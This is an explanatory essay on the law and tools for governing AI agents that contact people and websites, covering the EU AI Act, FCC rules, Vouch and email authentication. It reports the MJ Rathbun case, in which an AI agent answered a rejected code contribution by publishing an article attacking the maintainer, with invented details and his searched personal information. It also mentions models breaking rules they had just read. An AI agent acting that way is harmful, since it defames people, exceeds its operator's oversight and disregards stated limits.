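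Goldman also asks how the ruling affects customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon's computers, Amazon could in theory accuse them of hacking. That claim would be weak against a customer who logs in to her own account, because *Van Buren* suggests that breaking a rule about how to use a system is different from breaking into it. But the Supreme Court left open whether a limit that exists only in a contract can ever make access unauthorized.

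So a site can withhold its consent, but not every unwelcome visit is a crime. Suppose Pratt agreed, when she opened her patient account, that no software may cancel an operation. If her assistant sends a cancellation anyway, she has broken the agreement and the clinic can refuse to act on the message. It could also suspend her online account, as long as she can still ring. On the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, breaking the agreement wouldn't make her a hacker. The term would probably not bind a stranger whose agent only reads the opening hours, because the stranger never agreed to it.

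This gives both sides less than they want. Pratt can't make the clinic accept her assistant, and the clinic has to enforce its rules itself, using software that can tell the assistant from Pratt. Goldman worries that sites will respond by writing more restrictive terms, until people can't safely visit a page without checking whether they are allowed to. The danger is small with a single clinic, because patients can complain or go elsewhere. It is greater with a site as large as Amazon that offers its own competing agent.

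Some shops negotiate terms instead of refusing agents. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, lets agents find products and pay through its own checkout. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have published a standard under which the merchant remains the seller when a customer buys through an agent. These arrangements let a shop decide in advance what agents may do, and they give agents a reason to identify themselves.

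## What say do people have when an agent approaches them?

A company of Amazon's size can block an agent, sue its maker or negotiate terms. The clinic's receptionist can do none of this when an AI voice rings the desk or an agent writes to her own inbox. She might reasonably want to know that she is dealing with an AI, know whose it is, and be able to refuse such contact in advance. Having one of these rights doesn't give her the others. If a voice opens with "I'm an AI assistant", she learns that it is an AI but not who sent it, and she learns this only after picking up the phone.

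### The duty to disclose in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to design the AI systems they provide so that people who interact with them directly learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings or handle correspondence. According to the Commission, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If Fernhill can't predict whether its assistant will reach a person or another program, it should build the assistant to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

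The duty to disclose whom an agent acts for has a weaker legal basis. Article 50 itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI. The duty to name the principal comes from the guidelines, which aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also don't call for the operator's name, so the receptionist would learn that the assistant acts for Joan Pratt, but not that Fernhill runs it and could stop it.

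The notice has to be obvious to the person receiving it. The European Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions or in hidden data, or that rely on vague words such as "assistant". Fernhill's signed identity record therefore isn't enough unless the clinic's software displays it. An email with an AI label at the top would be enough.

No notice is necessary when it's obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission accepts this only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant for professional developers meets this test, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. The other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes, though not a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public. The duty to give notice also doesn't apply if the assistant drafts an email and Pratt checks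 and sends it herself.

Anyone can complain to the national authority, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Open-source systems must still comply, but free components that aren't AI systems on their own are exempt. If Pratt's nephew builds his agent from such components, it is unclear whether he or anyone else counts as its provider.

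Article 50 doesn't give the receptionist a right to refuse. Older EU privacy rules require prior consent for automated marketing calls and most marketing emails, but that requirement doesn't cover a patient's booking because it isn't marketing.

### Consent to calls in the United States

American law gives people more power to refuse, mainly for telephone calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated speech counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use it therefore need the called person's prior express consent, except in an emergency or under another exemption, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024).

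The law covers mobile phones, home lines and a few other kinds of line, but probably not the clinic's ordinary office line. If the office line isn't covered, an agent could ring the receptionist at work without asking first, but it would still have to ask before ringing her own mobile.

Callers must also identify the company responsible and offer a way to opt out, according to Shankaran, who founded the voice-agent company CallSphere. No general rule yet requires them to disclose that the voice is AI. In September 2024 the FCC proposed requiring this disclosure both when callers ask for consent and at the start of the call, but Shankaran reports that the rule was still not final in May 2026. The privacy group EPIC supported the proposal and asked that calls with interactive AI require explicit consent. It also noted that many AI-voice calls are harmless, such as those giving the time of a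 medical appointment.

How well the right to refuse protects people depends on what counts as consent and how they can withdraw it. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (April 2026) reported two court decisions that could change whether prerecorded sales calls require written consent. A draft order in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), prepared for the agency's September meeting, would let a caller treat "stop" as covering only one category of informational call and choose the only method people may use to opt out.

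The narrower "stop" makes sense because under the FCC's broader rule, which it has postponed until January 2027, a patient who stopped payment reminders would also lose appointment reminders. Banks and consumer groups both wanted the change, although some of them asked that callers still offer a way to refuse everything. The FCC's draft leaves that request for later consultation. Letting callers choose the opt-out method seems riskier for recipients, because a caller gains from making it inconvenient to opt out.

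State laws also require disclosure in some cases. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires a business to tell consumers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask, and some licensed professionals must disclose it from the start in high-risk dealings. Utah's law protects customers from a business's AI, so it would do little for a receptionist contacted by a customer's agent.

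| Law | Must an agent disclose that it is AI? | Must it disclose whose it is? | Can people refuse in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, according to non-binding guidelines | No |
| US rule on AI-voice calls | Not yet | The caller must name the company responsible | Yes, on mobile phones and home lines |
| California's bot law | When hiding it would mislead people into a purchase or a vote | No | No |
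| Utah's disclosure law | When a consumer asks, and earlier in some professional services | No | No |

### What agents disclosed before the EU rule

For 21 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is AI. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally left disclosure to those businesses.

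Staufer and colleagues read public documents and didn't test the products, so some products may disclose more than their makers wrote down. The index predates the Article 50 duties by seven months, so it shows how much change the duties required of many companies but not whether companies now comply.

### An agent with a name but no known owner

Chan and colleagues warned that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. A case from February 2026 shows that even knowing which one may not be enough. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer who reviews code that others propose for Matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. AI-written submissions were overwhelming the volunteers, so Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in each new contribution.

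An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make a piece of software faster. Shambaugh closed the request because he had set that task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent responded by publishing an article that called him insecure and prejudiced. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched for his personal information and past contributions, and that it presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

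Shambaugh already knew that the author was an AI, so he didn't have to fear an obsessive person who might hurt him. He explains this in a later post, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces. He also knew which AI it was. The agent used the same account throughout, so he could reconstruct its activity and found that it had published the article eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work.

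He still couldn't find anyone to take responsibility. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer without registering. Its operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" with little supervision and denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. The agent kept running for six days after publishing the article. Its account went inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

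Nobody can check the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without such an order, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. Whichever is true, Shambaugh had nobody to complain to while the agent was still running.

Shambaugh contrasts this with an incident a few days later, when the news site Ars Technica published quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site and its reporter apologised. Rathbun's operator was anonymous and so had no public reputation to protect.

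Shambaugh wants rules that make agents' operators traceable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. Such rules would also expose hobbyists who have done nothing wrong, and an angry crowd could misuse a published name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them for this reason. A platform such as GitHub could instead hold the operator's name in confidence. It could also suspend a misbehaving agent at once without knowing who runs it.

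### Letting in people whom somebody knows

Open-source projects had a reason to protect themselves even before this case. Writing code used to take enough effort to put off most people who weren't serious. Now anyone can produce a plausible change in minutes, and a volunteer still has to read it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, describe how a leader of the software project Node.js used an AI tool to write a 19,000-line submission to it. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions to the project.

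In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, known online as mitchellh, released *Vouch*, a tool that admits only people whom a trusted member has vouched for (mitchellh, 2026).

1. A project keeps a public text file of usernames. A plain name means that somebody has vouched for the person, and a minus sign in front means that somebody has denounced them.
2. When someone submits code or reports a fault, the tool looks up the name. It can automatically close submissions from people who aren't on the list.
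3. A trusted member adds a newcomer by writing "vouch" in a comment, or blocks someone by writing "denounce", with an optional reason.
4. The project can also read other projects' files, so that someone who has earned trust in one is welcome in the next.

Part of a file might look like this:

```
github:joanp
-github:fastfix-77 Sent untested code twice
```

If a project requires a vouch, an operator gains nothing by whitewashing, because the tool blocks new names as well as denounced ones. But projects can also set the tool to block only denounced users, in which case fastfix-77 can come back as fastfix-78. The tool automatically lets through accounts that GitHub classes as bots, but many agents use ordinary accounts and are still checked.

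Hashimoto calls the tool experimental and reports no figures on how much unwanted work it prevents. The tool wouldn't have stopped Rathbun's article, since Shambaugh had already refused the code and the agent published its attack on a separate website. A vouch can also mislead, because a trusted person can leave an agent running under their account.

Newcomers bear most of the burden. Someone who knows nobody in a project must find a member to vouch for them before anyone will look at their code. Sharing lists between projects reduces this effort but spreads mistakes, and one unfair denunciation could shut a person out of many projects. One developer has already combined the public files into a score for each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects (rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*). He planned to have the tool use this score to approve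 people automatically. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) calls trust that carries over between projects promising, but warns that it could turn open source into a closed system.

Reviewers care more about how a newcomer behaves than about an existing reputation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them what makes a newcomer's AI-written code credible. 82.4% said a professional response to the first feedback was highly influential, and 81.2% said the same of proper evidence of testing. This suggests a gentler rule than requiring a vouch, in which a project could let an unknown contributor submit one small, tested change and close the request if nobody answers the reviewer's questions. An agent can answer questions too, so the rule would filter out careless operators better than determined ones.

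### A policy that agents could read

The receptionist might prefer to state her terms once. Open-source projects can already do this in a file called AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for coding agents. Yang and her co-authors studied 67 prominent projects with rules on AI, and some used this file to address the tools directly. Rules on AI are still uncommon. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) cites a count of 118 AI policies, many of them vague, among 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub.

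A person could publish something similar. For the receptionist, it might read:

```
address:      reception@clinic.example
agents may:   send one message for each booking
must state:   that they are AI, the operator, the patient
may not:      telephone, or contact staff at home
after a no:   do not reply or try again
valid until:  31 December 2027
```

Agents have no agreed place to look for this file. A website has a fixed address for robots.txt, but a phone number or an email address has nothing comparable, and most people don't own a domain. Even if agents found the policy, they might not follow it. In the scraping tests, models often broke rules they had just read. The receptionist couldn't punish an agent that ignored her unless she knew who ran it. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable policy for open-source projects, cautions that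 contributors' statements about their use of AI may be incomplete or strategic.

A public list of refusals can also backfire. In 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered a national "do not email" list and advised Congress against it. Spammers could have used the list to find working addresses, and nobody could have identified the senders who ignored it. The FTC recommended finding a way to authenticate senders first.

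### What call lists and spam filters achieved

The FTC had more success with telephone calls. It opened its Do Not Call Registry in 2003, and companies that sell by phone must remove the registered numbers from their call lists. In a Harris Interactive survey in January 2004, 92% of people who had registered said they were getting fewer sales calls. The survey relied on people's impressions, but the effect is large enough to be believable. The drop came mostly from companies that obeyed because they could be fined. Fraudsters ignored the registry, and the FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about anything else.

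In email, by contrast, the recipient's mail provider does the enforcing. For decades, anyone could put any name in the "From" line, just as any program can copy a user-agent string. Three standards now make this harder. Under SPF, a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server signs each message. Under DMARC, the domain publishes what recipients should do with messages that fail both checks, such as rejecting them.

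These standards spread when large providers began to require them. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Google started requiring some form of authentication. That figure doesn't measure the drop in spam, since a spammer can authenticate a newly bought domain. But authentication does let the provider identify the sending domain and count complaints against it.

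Providers also use blocklists, which are shared lists of network addresses known to send spam. *An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists* (Jung and Sit, 2004) found that 80% of the spam sources identified in email traffic at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory were on at least one of seven popular lists. The lists were useful but incomplete, and changing addresses took more effort then than it does now for an agent in a rented data centre.

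A similar arrangement for agents would put the receptionist's policy in her email or phone settings. Her provider would check who sent each message and apply her terms before anything reached her. She wouldn't have to publish her address, and an agent couldn't avoid the policy by not reading it.

A setting that only blocked messages labelled as AI would penalise agents that label their messages honestly, as blocking by user-agent string does. The provider should therefore also limit unknown senders that contact many people, whether or not their messages are labelled as AI, and count complaints against the operator. A patient's first email to a clinic would still arrive, but an agent that wrote to four hundred clinics in an hour would have to identify its operator before it could write to more.
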